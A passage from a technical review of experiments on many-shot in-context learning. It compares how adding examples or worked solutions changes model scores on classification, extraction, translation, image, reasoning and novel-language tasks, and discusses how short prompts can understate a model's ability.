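The base version of the same model, which had no instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to follow instructions), reached only 35.9% with 5,390 examples. This is hard to reconcile with the 88% that the much older Llama-2 reached with fewer than 2,000, especially since Bertsch and colleagues also used mostly models without instruction tuning. They restricted outputs to valid labels, which may explain much of the difference. Without that restriction, they found lower scores, particularly on datasets with many labels, although the curves kept roughly the same shape. The 50-point difference between the two studies on the same dataset is larger than most of the gains from extra examples reported in either. Comparing scores across studies is therefore of very little use for judging the effect of adding examples.

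### Summarisation, extraction and translation

The gains are smaller when the model has to write text. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with short summaries, Bertsch and colleagues saw improvement up to at least 250 examples. They scored each summary by its similarity to a human-written one, and the best score was 79.8 for the original Llama-2 and only 81.2 for the version with the longest context window. Zou and colleagues used English news articles and could fit at most 220 in the prompt. Most of their models improved as the prompt got longer, but by less and less.

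*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports results on 18 datasets for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B. The experimenters doubled the number of examples until they ran out of data or filled the context window, and repeated each test three to ten times. Scores generally rose with more examples, but in summarisation, where the examples are longest, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores rose and then fell.

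In information extraction the gains are large, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the first four examples. Upasani and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on FDA and SWDE, in which the model pulls specified facts out of documents, and on translation between English and German:

| Task | Baseline | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (accuracy, %) | 39.7 | 86.8 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
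| SWDE (accuracy, %) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |
| German to English (BLEU) | 44.8 | 46.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

On FDA, a test without examples would understate the model's ability by 50 points, while a test with four examples would understate it by only about three. Only exact matches count as correct, so the first examples probably helped mostly by showing how to write the answer. These runs stop at 32 examples, so they can't rule out further gains with more examples.

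The studies disagree on translation. Zou and colleagues found no clear trend for Tamil, Chinese or Spanish as they lengthened the prompt, but they cite Agarwal and colleagues as finding consistent gains for Gemini 1.5 Pro in Kurdish and Tamil. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to model size and to how proficient each model is in the languages. Compression may also have contributed, since they ran their largest open-weight models in compressed form. In their comparison, the compressed and full versions of Llama 3.1 70B showed matching trends on every kind of task except translation, which makes the translation result their least secure.

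Like some other studies, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* found gains from adding examples, but they were modest. For languages with few written texts, extra examples raised the ChrF++ score, which measures overlap in short strings of letters and words, by about 0.04 on average, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the gain came by the time the examples took up 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of a million-token window.

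The curve also depends on how experimenters fill the context window when they run out of examples. Zou and colleagues repeat examples, so the longest prompts on some of their curves add little new information. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, the model instead writes new examples and then filters out the poor ones, which improved performance by 5% on tasks with too little data. A curve that flattens because examples are repeated could therefore have kept rising with new ones.

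### Images

Image classification provides the best evidence that a prompt with a handful of examples can understate a model. Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on ten datasets, with up to about 2,000 example images. Six of the ten are shown here, with accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Classes | Examples available | Test images | GPT-4o, zero-shot and best | Gemini 1.5 Pro, zero-shot and best |
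|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin diseases) | 7 | 805 | 210 | 34.9, 53.6 | 33.3, 56.5 |
| FIVES (eye diseases) | 4 | 400 | 120 | 31.7, 37.5 | 25.8, 55.0 |
| EuroSAT (land use from satellites) | 10 | 1,000 | 300 | 55.4, 84.2 | 36.2, 74.2 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 35 | 1,750 | 700 | 83.1, 94.1 | 85.3, 97.4 |
| DTD (textures) | 47 | 2,350 | 940 | 39.3, 74.5 | 69.9, 83.2 |
| DrugOOD Assay (drug binding) | 2 | 1,600 | 200 | 50.0, 55.0 | 48.0, 55.5 |

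Averaged over all ten datasets, both models gained 17 points between zero-shot and their best number of examples. Jiang and colleagues used the same number of images from each class where the dataset allowed it, so ten EuroSAT examples show one labeled image of every kind of land use. Gemini's accuracy rose another 31 points between those ten examples and its best result. On HAM10000, it rose 16 points after the model had seen one image of each of the seven skin diseases. By then the model had already seen the labels and the answer format, so these gains can't come from learning them, although much of the gain on Clinic-150 may.

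Gemini's accuracy on nine of the ten datasets rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so going from 10 to 100 examples helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On five datasets, accuracy was still improving at the largest number of examples tested.

GPT-4o's accuracy changed less regularly. On many datasets it fell sharply with the first few examples, then rose well above its zero-shot level. GPT-3 had shown a similar dip with a single example on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. An evaluator who tested only zero and five examples on such a dataset would conclude that examples reduce accuracy. Jiang and colleagues summarise each curve by fitting a line through the zero-shot score, whose slope is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in examples. For GPT-4o on Oxford Pets the slope is −3.7, even though the model's best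 score was 11 points above zero-shot.

The "best" scores need some caution because each comes from the number of examples that did best on the test images themselves. On DrugOOD, a task with two possible answers, the models peaked at 55.0% and 55.5%. Tossing a coin for each of the 200 images, and repeating the whole test ten times, would give a best score of about 55% on average, so there is no sign that either model learned anything on this task. The larger gains are far too big to be explained by this kind of luck.

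To save money, the experimenters put up to 50 test images in one request. Even in the zero-shot tests, which had no solved examples, the model therefore saw other images of the same kind and its own earlier answers. This raised Gemini's zero-shot accuracy substantially on three datasets. On those datasets, the gains from adding examples would probably be larger if measured against a zero-shot test with one image per request.

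### When more examples lower the score

The formulas in the previous section describe curves that rise and level off. Several of the measured curves turn down. In Zou and colleagues' table, Mistral Large lost 16 points between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 70B lost 13. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdapShot*, report falls at much shorter lengths. These are their scores for Qwen2.5-7B on four language tasks, as the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference:

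| Task | 0 examples | 8 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence acceptable?) | 16.9 | 48.4 | 48.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 20.3 | 54.1 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 29.8 | 31.8 | 56.0 | 52.2 | out of memory |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 30.9 | 23.6 | out of memory |

Ou and colleagues don't report how many test questions or repeats they used, so the small differences may be noise. The drop on QNLI from 78.0% to 66.7% would be hard to attribute to chance even if the test had only 200 questions. A much smaller model, openPangu 1B, scored lower on QNLI with 128 examples (54.6%) than with eight (69.9%) or none (67.9%).

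QNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Qwen scored 20.3% without examples, almost certainly because the scoring rejected most of its answers for their wording. The rise to 78.0% therefore reflects some improvement at the task and a great deal of improvement in how the model phrased its answers.

One of at least three possible explanations for falling scores is too little training on long texts. Zou and colleagues suspect that Llama 3.1 declines at 128,000 tokens because the long documents in its instruction training averaged only about 38,000. GLM-4, whose developers chose the lengths of its training texts carefully, kept improving up to the longest prompts tested. But Qwen2 held steady even though it was trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and then extended to 128,000 by a mathematical adjustment, so the length of the training texts can't be the only factor.

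Transformers weigh every part of the prompt against every other, and *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* suggests that attention may become diluted, with each useful example getting a smaller share of the weight as the number of examples grows. This is plausible, but the paper's only evidence for it is the fall in scores.

*Noisy examples and the training objective.* In *More is not always better?*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025) attribute the decline in performance as examples are added to errors and irrelevant material that accumulate in the examples, and to the standard way of training models to predict text. They fine-tuned models on 50 tasks, with 1 to 350 examples, using a modified objective that gives noisy examples less weight and pushes many-shot performance above zero-shot. Performance improved, including on kinds of task outside the fine-tuning data. This shows that training can reduce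 the decline, but it doesn't establish the cause, because practice with many-shot prompts might help for other reasons. The prompts held at most 8,000 tokens, so if scores fall even at that length, an overfull context window can't be the whole explanation.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* partly supports the part about noise, but only for certain tasks. Adding faulty examples hurt performance little on relatively simple tasks but much more on translation into languages with very few texts. Noise is therefore a better explanation for falling translation scores than for falling scores on Banking77.

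The drop in scores seems to depend largely on the model. The same long prompts lowered the scores of Llama and Mistral but not those of Qwen2 and GLM-4. Repeated examples therefore don't explain most of the drop. On TREC, about an eighth of the 128,000-token prompt would be repeats, and Qwen2 and GLM-4 were given the same ones. At 128,000 tokens, Llama's summaries also grew longer, included details that were not in the reference and exceeded the single sentence requested. Llama had lost some of its ability to follow instructions at that length, so its score there is a poor guide to how well it can summarise.

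### The order of the examples

When a prompt contains only a few examples, their order can change a model's answers considerably, but this effect weakens as the number of examples grows. Bertsch and colleagues reshuffled the same examples and counted how many predictions changed. On every dataset, reshuffling 1,000 examples changed fewer than half as many predictions as reshuffling ten.

Grouping the examples by label still lowered accuracy sharply. With 1,169 examples on Clinic-150, the 32,000-token Llama-2 lost 25.7 points. Grouping made little difference with few examples, because most labels appeared at most once. An evaluator who pastes in a training file sorted by label could therefore see accuracy stall as the prompt grows and mistake this for the model's limit.

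The other studies seem to disagree about whether the order of examples matters. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* reports that order has no effect, while Upasani and colleagues call many-shot prompting highly sensitive to it, but they measured different things. The first study compared rules for ordering, such as putting the examples most similar to the test question last, and found nearly the same average accuracy for each (53.4% to 53.9% in classification). The second measured the spread between individual shuffles, which was two to three points, though some of that spread may come from drawing different examples as well as reordering them. No ordering rule was reliably better, but a single run can still be off by a couple of points. An error of that size makes little difference to a gain of 37 points, but it could undermine a plateau inferred from a difference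 of 1.5 points.

### Stronger and newer models

Most of these experiments used models that were small or are now old, but Bertsch and colleagues gave between 50 and 3,000 Clinic-150 examples to two of the strongest models of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Accuracy kept rising beyond the usual few-shot number of examples but levelled off early. This time the experimenters did not restrict the output, and they attributed at least part of the rise to fewer invalid labels. Invalid labels kept getting rarer after accuracy stopped improving, which suggests that the models were replacing invalid answers with valid but wrong ones.

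The test used one fairly easy dataset, with one run for each number of examples. It began at 50 examples, so it can't show how much a five- or ten-example prompt would have missed. The results fit the idea that stronger models need fewer examples for simple tasks. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports the same pattern within the few-shot range, with proprietary models gaining less from examples than open ones. The paper's explanation is that better-trained models start with stronger priors about the task. They may also start closer to the maximum score.

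Many-shot prompting still matters for strong models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which like Claude were leading models in 2024, gained 17 points on average from example images that year, while Claude levelled off on Clinic-150. The task's room for improvement probably matters more than the model's general strength.

A search of preprints found no many-shot experiment of this kind on a frontier model of 2026, though one may exist. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* includes Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4, which are among the more recent open-weight models. It uses ten fixed sets of examples per task and balances labels wherever possible, which helps separate real gains from a shift towards common answers, but it stops at 32 examples. It is therefore unknown whether today's strongest models would still gain 30 points on satellite images. They might gain less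 than older models because they can already do more without examples, or gain more because they make better use of a long prompt.

### What a rising curve leaves open

These experiments show that the same model can score much lower on the same questions with a short prompt than with a long one. It is less clear how much of that gap a better short prompt would close. Bertsch and colleagues gave no instructions, and Zou and colleagues gave minimal ones. Listing the labels might close part of the gap, but neither study measured how much. This is less of a concern for the gains on EuroSAT and HAM10000, because the short prompts there already showed every label.

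Even on EuroSAT, the curve doesn't show what Gemini learned from the later examples. It may have learned what pasture looks like from orbit, or it may already have been able to recognize pasture and needed a thousand images to learn how this dataset separates it from other vegetation. Slow recognition under the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues would also produce a rising curve. The scores also don't show whether a model was trained on the dataset itself. Zou and colleagues set that question aside, arguing that extra examples should help, or at least do no harm, either way. This is a fair reason to treat a falling curve as a weakness of the model, but it doesn't help explain a rising one.

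## Experiments that add worked solutions on reasoning tasks

A demonstration for a mathematics or logic problem usually includes a chain of thought, the written steps from the question to the answer. Ordinary chat models mostly gain a little from the first few worked solutions and not much after that. Results conflict for reasoning models, which write an extended chain of thought before they answer. In one study a single worked solution lowers the score, while in another the score is still rising at 128 solutions.

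### Models that answer without extended reasoning

Zou and colleagues found that mathematics scores rose with longer prompts only when the examples included step-by-step solutions, and only in stronger models. Qwen2 models improved clearly up to about 16,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 models up to 64,000. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, new examples helped only if they came with the experts' explanations.

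On eleven tasks, most of them reasoning tasks, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose only from 53.3 with 1,000 tokens of examples to 56.4 with 16,000, while its classification average rose by 34 points. At 128,000 tokens, its score on the eleven tasks fell to 18.6. The model repeated itself in loops and made arithmetic mistakes that it had avoided with shorter prompts. For example, it gave 42 as the number of ways to choose two things from nine, when the answer is 36.

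Upasani and colleagues saw the improvement stop much earlier in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, four examples raised accuracy from 87.6% to 94.7%, and 32 examples raised it only to 94.8%. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 48.0% without examples to 51.9% with four, then fell to 48.8% with 32. They also tried written reasoning traces on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset, where the score again peaked at four examples and later declined. They suggest that long traces compete for the model's attention.

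The peak at four may be chance, since a few points' difference means little on so few questions. The traces also came from GPQA Diamond itself. The experimenters had another model, gpt-oss-120b, answer the 198 questions and kept the 133 traces that ended correctly. If the prompt sometimes included the question under test and its answer, longer prompts would have raised the score. That possibility can't explain a decline, but it makes the scores hard to interpret.

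### A few examples can carry most of the gain

A score can rise with the number of examples because a larger random set is more likely to include a helpful example. If one example in twenty is very helpful, a random set of ten includes at least one of these 40% of the time, and a set of fifty does so 92% of the time.

In *From Few to Many*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how individual examples affect Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. They scored many random subsets of the examples, fitted a statistical model to estimate each example's contribution, and ranked the examples by that estimate. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the top examples did almost as well as all 42. On a task about naming shapes, the top ten matched or beat the bottom thirty. Adding more examples to the best ones eventually lowered accuracy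 on that task, whereas accuracy kept rising as random sets grew.

They then compared ways of using 75 solved questions on each of 16 tasks. Gemini wrote the worked solutions itself:

| What the prompt contained | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All 75 questions with answers only | 74.2 |
| All 75 with Gemini's solutions, right or wrong | 74.1 |
| Only the solutions that reached the right answer | 79.6 |
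| The best subset of those that a search found | 82.1 |
| New solutions, written with good examples as a guide, after two rounds of search | 87.1 |

The search needed correct answers only for the 75 example questions, which were separate from the test questions. So the prompt with all 75 examples understated the model's ability by 13 points, and removing examples was part of the remedy. If accuracy rises as more randomly chosen examples are added, that is weak evidence that a task needs many examples, since a shorter prompt with better ones might do as well.

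### Up to 128 worked solutions

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct comparison between reasoning models and models without extended reasoning. They used GSM8K, several subjects from the MATH competition problems, and DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective novels. The reasoning models were Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The others were two Llama models and two Qwen2.5 models. They stopped at 128 examples because a worked geometry solution can be about thirty times as long as a Banking77 example.

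Models without extended reasoning improved steadily with more classification examples, but their scores became unstable and often fell with more worked solutions. Even Llama 3.3 70B got worse on mathematics. QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and the two Qwen3 models improved with more worked solutions.

Chung and colleagues plot the models without extended reasoning on a rescaled axis that gives every curve the same spread, so a one-point fluctuation can look as large as a thirty-point rise. The contrast is less clear in their averages over five orderings. On geometry, Qwen2.5-14B was nearly flat, going from 58.4% with 16 examples to 57.4% with 90, while Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.6% to 32.8%.

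The reasoning models' curves are also less regular than the summary suggests. These are accuracies in per cent for Qwen3-14B and OpenAI's gpt-5.2, the newest model in the study:

| Task | Model | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Geometry | gpt-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
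| Number theory | gpt-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| DetectiveQA | Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| DetectiveQA | gpt-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Qwen3-14B gained seven percentage points on geometry, entirely when the number of examples rose from 64 to 128. The percentages imply 479 geometry questions, so it got 33 more right, probably too many for chance alone. gpt-5.2 did not improve on geometry. DetectiveQA seems to have had only 154 questions, of which Qwen3-14B got five fewer right and gpt-5.2 got eight more right.

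None of these curves includes a score without examples, so a model that scores higher with 128 examples than with 16 might still do worse than with none. Qwen3-14B's 66% on geometry gives some reason to worry about this. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) reports that Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model half the size, solves 95.2% of MATH-500 without examples. MATH-500 is drawn from all subjects in the same dataset, so it isn't a fair match for geometry alone, but 66% is still surprisingly low. Chung and colleagues counted only exact matches with the reference answer, so some answers marked wrong may be correct but in a different notation. More examples could then raise the score by showing the model the dataset's notation.

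### Methods, answers and the model's own solutions

Chung and colleagues argue that the reasoning models learn procedures from the examples. To test this, they kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced all the worked solutions with the one from the first example, so the solutions in the other examples no longer matched their questions.

| Model | Solutions | 16 examples | 128 examples |
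|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Real | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Replaced | 57.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Real | 66.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Replaced | 67.0 | 70.6 |

They point out that the replacement does not lower scores with 16 examples and lowers them by one to three points with 128. Yet Qwen3-8B kept more than eight of its nine points of improvement with no relevant solutions after the first example, and Qwen3-14B kept about half of its gain. The differences with 128 examples are six and twelve questions. The models may have learned some methods from the solutions, but most of the improvement must come from something else, such as the answers, their notation or the questions themselves.

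They also had each model write its own worked solutions to the example questions. Models were more accurate with these than with the dataset's solutions, even when the experimenters deliberately chose solutions with wrong answers. On geometry, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35.6% with 16 of its own wrong solutions and 23.6% with 16 correct ones from the dataset. Adding more solutions by a stronger model could also lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on number theory fell from 89.6% with 32 solutions by Qwen3-14B to 81.2% with 128.

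Chung and colleagues conclude that a model can follow solutions in its own style more easily. This may be right, but it is less clear how a model would learn a procedure from solutions that reach the wrong answer. They also gave Qwen3-14B the first solution it had written to each number theory question, right or wrong. Its accuracy rose from 89.3% with 16 examples to 94.4% with 128, averaged over five orderings. Apart from the questions, the prompt contained only text the model could already write. The extra examples are therefore very unlikely to have supplied the ability, so the five-point gain is an elicitation gap between the 16-example and 128-example prompts.

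### Examples and thinking tokens

Reasoning models do most of their reasoning in thinking tokens, which come before the final answer. When the number of geometry examples in the prompt rose from 16 to 128, Qwen3-14B used 24% fewer thinking tokens and became more accurate. Chung and colleagues infer that the model had learned the procedures from the prompt and needed less deliberation.

But useless added text also shortens thinking. Rodionov and colleagues found that putting passages of Shakespeare before problems shortened the thinking of all five reasoning models they tested. Qwen3.5-27B, a model from 2026, used 16,415 thinking tokens instead of 28,771 on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. On easier problems, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text could shorten its thinking by 18%.

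Another of their set-ups is close to a one-shot prompt. The model worked on an unrelated problem before receiving the test question in the same conversation. On GPQA Diamond, this cut the average number of thinking tokens used by Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview by 74%, while accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Kimi K2 Thinking used 58% fewer thinking tokens, but its accuracy fell by eight points.

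Shorter thinking alone therefore isn't evidence that a model has learned from its examples. It would be more informative to know which part of the thinking got shorter. In Qwen3-32B, irrelevant text made the first candidate answer come only 12% sooner, but shortened the checking after it by 36%. When the experimenters cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue, it stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with the problem alone and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of extra text. If examples teach a method, the model should also reach its first answer sooner. Chung and colleagues report only the total length of the thinking, so the examples may have helped Qwen3-14B while the length of the prompt also made it check its work less.

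### Why similar problems make poor examples

On Banking77, a model can often copy the label of the most similar query in the prompt. Chung and colleagues tested whether similar examples also help with reasoning. For each test question, they ranked the training questions by similarity of wording and meaning, then built one prompt from the most similar and another from the least similar. Averaged over five models, the most similar examples gave the best results on Banking77. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, they gave worse results than both the least similar examples and a set chosen without regard to similarity.

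In one of their cases, the test question is about a right-angled triangle with short sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the long side at 90° and splits it in two, and the model has to find the length of the longer piece. The long side is 100, and the smaller triangle containing the longer piece has the same proportions as the whole, so the piece is $80 \times 80/100 = 64$. The retrieved example also has right-angled triangles with shared sides and asks for a length. But its triangles all have an angle of 60°, and its solution halves a side twice, from 24 to 12 to 6. A model that copies this method will get the wrong answer.

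Diversity may matter too. A prompt full of near neighbours covers fewer methods than one with randomly chosen examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of less variety from the effect of a misleading solution.

*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports more signs of copying. Five open-weight reasoning models were given one to three long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to problems similar to the test question. Compared with zero-shot prompting, one example lowered accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, three examples lowered accuracy by 4 to 8%. The individual AIME figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems, but accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks. Unfamiliar style can't fully explain the drop, since two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

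In one failure, an example and the test question both used the digits 1 to 8. The example split the digits into two groups with sums near 18, and the model did the same on the test question, which was about divisibility by 22, where the split didn't apply. In another failure, the model should have learned from the example to list every forbidden seating arrangement. Instead it copied the example's rule against two people sitting together, although the test question forbade only three in a row.

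Wang and colleagues chose their examples by similarity, a method that also failed in the experiments by Chung and colleagues, so their result doesn't show that every worked solution harms a reasoning model. The same kind of examples helped when they had the model compare the example with the new problem, note which ideas carried over, and then solve the problem without the example in view. Compared with answering directly, this raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME from 34% to 48% and that of the reasoning model o1-mini by 2.7 points.

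### The order of worked solutions

The order of classification examples matters less as the prompt grows, but Chung and colleagues report that the order of worked solutions matters more. They shuffled the same examples five times and found that the standard deviation of the accuracy grew with the number of examples. In their view, a model builds up a method as it reads, sudden changes of topic disrupt that method, and a longer random sequence contains more of these changes.

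A repeat on newly sampled examples supports the claim only in part:

| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | 90 (geometry) or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The spread grows steadily only for Qwen2.5-14B, and a standard deviation from five runs is very imprecise. The true value could easily be half or twice the estimate. The table does show that, unlike in classification, the spread doesn't reliably shrink.

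To measure jumps, Chung and colleagues convert each complete demonstration into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. An ordering then becomes a path through a space of many dimensions. If $s_i$ is the step that leads to demonstration $i$, meaning its embedding minus the previous one, then the path turns there by an angle $\theta_i$ with

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{s_i \cdot s_{i+1}}{|s_i|\,|s_{i+1}|}$$

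An angle of 0° means the path goes straight on, and 180° means it doubles back. Orderings with smaller average angles tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.55 between smoothness and accuracy. But the average angle can't easily explain a growing spread, because random orderings of many unrelated points turn by about 120° on average, and that average varies less between shuffles as the sequence gets longer.

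Their method, Curvilinear Demonstration Selection, looks for a smooth path. It gives each possible step from demonstration $i$ to demonstration $j$ a cost

$$D(i,j) = \delta_{ij} + \gamma_{ij}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is the distance between the two, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_{ij}$ estimates how sharply the path would have to turn. For this estimate, the method finds the demonstration nearest to the midpoint between $i$ and $j$ and calculates the turn needed to visit it after $j$. The turn is sharp if that demonstration lies between the two, so the cost discourages skipping over it. The method then searches for a cheap round trip through all the demonstrations, as in the travelling salesman problem, and cuts the trip at its longest step. For 128 demonstrations, this takes under a minute on an ordinary processor.

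The largest gain was 5.42 percentage points, for gpt-5.2 on geometry with 64 examples (75.37% to 80.79%). The average gain over all 24 combinations of task, model and number of examples was about 1.6 points, and five got slightly worse. The gains are measured against a single original ordering, so some may be due to that ordering happening to perform poorly.

A stricter test compares the smooth path with one that also keeps related problems together but makes sharp turns between them. The smooth path did better in all 16 comparisons, which is good evidence that order matters. However, its average advantage shrank from 4.1 points with 16 examples to 1.8 with 128, the reverse of what we'd expect if long prompts were more sensitive to order. With the smooth ordering, gpt-5.2 also did best on geometry with the fewest examples, scoring 81.2% with 16 and 76.0% with 128.

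### Less need for examples, or a greater ability to use them

Chung and colleagues favour the view that only reasoning models can use many worked solutions, because they have room to think about what the solutions have in common. Reasoning models might instead need examples less, because they can already work out a method for themselves. Chung and colleagues support their view by switching off Qwen3's thinking. With 128 geometry examples, this lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.1% to 65.8%. Qwen3-8B lost points on all three tasks, but Qwen3-14B's score on DetectiveQA didn't change.

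This shows that thinking helps with geometry, which it would probably do even without examples. To show that thinking helps the model *use* examples, we would also need its score with 16 examples and thinking off. If that score were 58%, the examples would have helped about as much without thinking as with it.

The evidence favors the view that reasoning models need examples less, at least in mathematics and science. Wang and colleagues measured the zero-shot score and found that adding examples lowered accuracy below it. Gpt-5.2 gained nothing on geometry between 16 and 128 examples, and o1-mini gained much less than GPT-4.1 from the method that extracts ideas from an example. But both views could be partly right. A few examples may interfere with a reasoning model's own approach, while a hundred may give it enough variety to recover and then improve, much as GPT-4o's accuracy on images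 dipped before it rose. Testing one reasoning model from zero to 128 examples, with thinking both on and off, would settle this, but nobody has yet published that curve.

A test that gives a reasoning model five worked solutions may understate its ability because the examples hurt, rather than because there are too few of them. The best way to elicit that ability may be a plain question with plenty of room to think. DeepSeek evaluated its R1 model without examples for this reason, as Wang and colleagues note. Still, a zero-shot score isn't a safe upper limit, since gpt-5.2 was still improving on DetectiveQA at 128 examples. An evaluator who tries many examples on a reasoning model should include solutions that the model wrote itself, because a poor result with a textbook's solutions may reflect the textbook's style. Recording the number of thinking tokens also helps. If accuracy and thinking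 both fall as the prompt grows, the model may have stopped checking its answers, and the lower score would be a poor measure of what it can do.

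## Experiments on tasks the model has not met in training

If a task was absent from a model's training data, the model can't just recognise it, so a score that rises with more examples is better evidence of learning. Researchers have run such tests with a language that has almost no written record, with hidden rules, and with data tables whose column names were removed. Examples helped most with the language, mainly by supplying vocabulary. With rules and tables, most models improved little, even where a simple statistical method kept learning from the same number of examples.

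### How to make a task new, and how novelty fails

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 500 sets of documents with tasks based on them. Experts invented some of the material, such as the laws and court cases of a fictional country. They altered other material, such as a scientific definition, so that a model relying on memory would go wrong. They also used very recent or specialised documents, such as manuals for new products. A company's private files would serve the same purpose, but outside researchers couldn't check the results.

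Researchers usually check whether a task is new to a model by testing the model without the supplied material. One model solved less than 1% of the CL-bench tasks without the documents, so it couldn't produce the answers from memory unaided, though it may still have had a latent ability to solve the tasks.

The check doesn't work when the task is to find a hidden rule. Without examples, the model can't tell which rule to apply, so it would fail even if it already knew the rule. This is a problem for *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from three public collections of programming problems. It keeps the original functions and uses newly generated inputs and outputs. The models have probably seen many of the functions in training, so the examples may only show the models which known rule to apply.

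A test can also lose its novelty after publication, because later models may train on it. Kalamang, a language spoken in Indonesia, had almost no presence on the web when Tanzer and colleagues published a translation benchmark for it in 2023. *SIEVE* (2026) still uses that benchmark but leaves out sample questions so that they don't leak into training data.

Researchers can also disguise public data. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the column names from well-known tables and rescaled every number to a whole number from 0 to 999. This makes it harder for a model to recall the dataset, but it also removes legitimate clues. With 32 examples from a table of customers who might cancel a service, TabuLa-8B, which was given the original column names, scored 91.4%, while no method without the names scored above 86.7%. We can't determine from the scores whether TabuLa-8B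 did better because it understood the names or because it remembered the data.

A task with new material can still draw on skills the model learned in training. One CL-bench task gives the model a manual for an invented drone-delivery system and asks for a sequence of commands. The commands are new, but the model has already seen programming in training. Dou and colleagues accept this, describing the knowledge as new and the reasoning as the model's own. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) go further in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*. They study a theoretical model where the training data are a mixture of tasks, and find that in-context learning in that setting is more about identifying a task than learning it. So it helps to ask which parts of a task are new, because a model may have met all the parts separately.

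### Translating Kalamang

Tanzer and colleagues' benchmark, *Machine Translation from One Book*, gives a model a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and roughly 400 Kalamang-English sentence pairs. The model then has to translate new sentences. Their results suggested that a model could learn to translate from a grammar book, as a linguist might.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubted that the book's grammatical explanations were responsible for the translation results. The book also contains more than 1,000 translated example sentences, and the original tests hadn't separated these from the explanations. Those tests used only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. Aycock and colleagues combined them into a set of 100 and separated the book's examples from its explanations.

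The table gives some of their results for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The scores are again ChrF++, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Material in the prompt | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's example sentences and words | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
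| About 1,200 sentence pairs from the book | 15,600 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Five of those pairs for each word to be translated | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| The 1,200 pairs, the word list and 400 more pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

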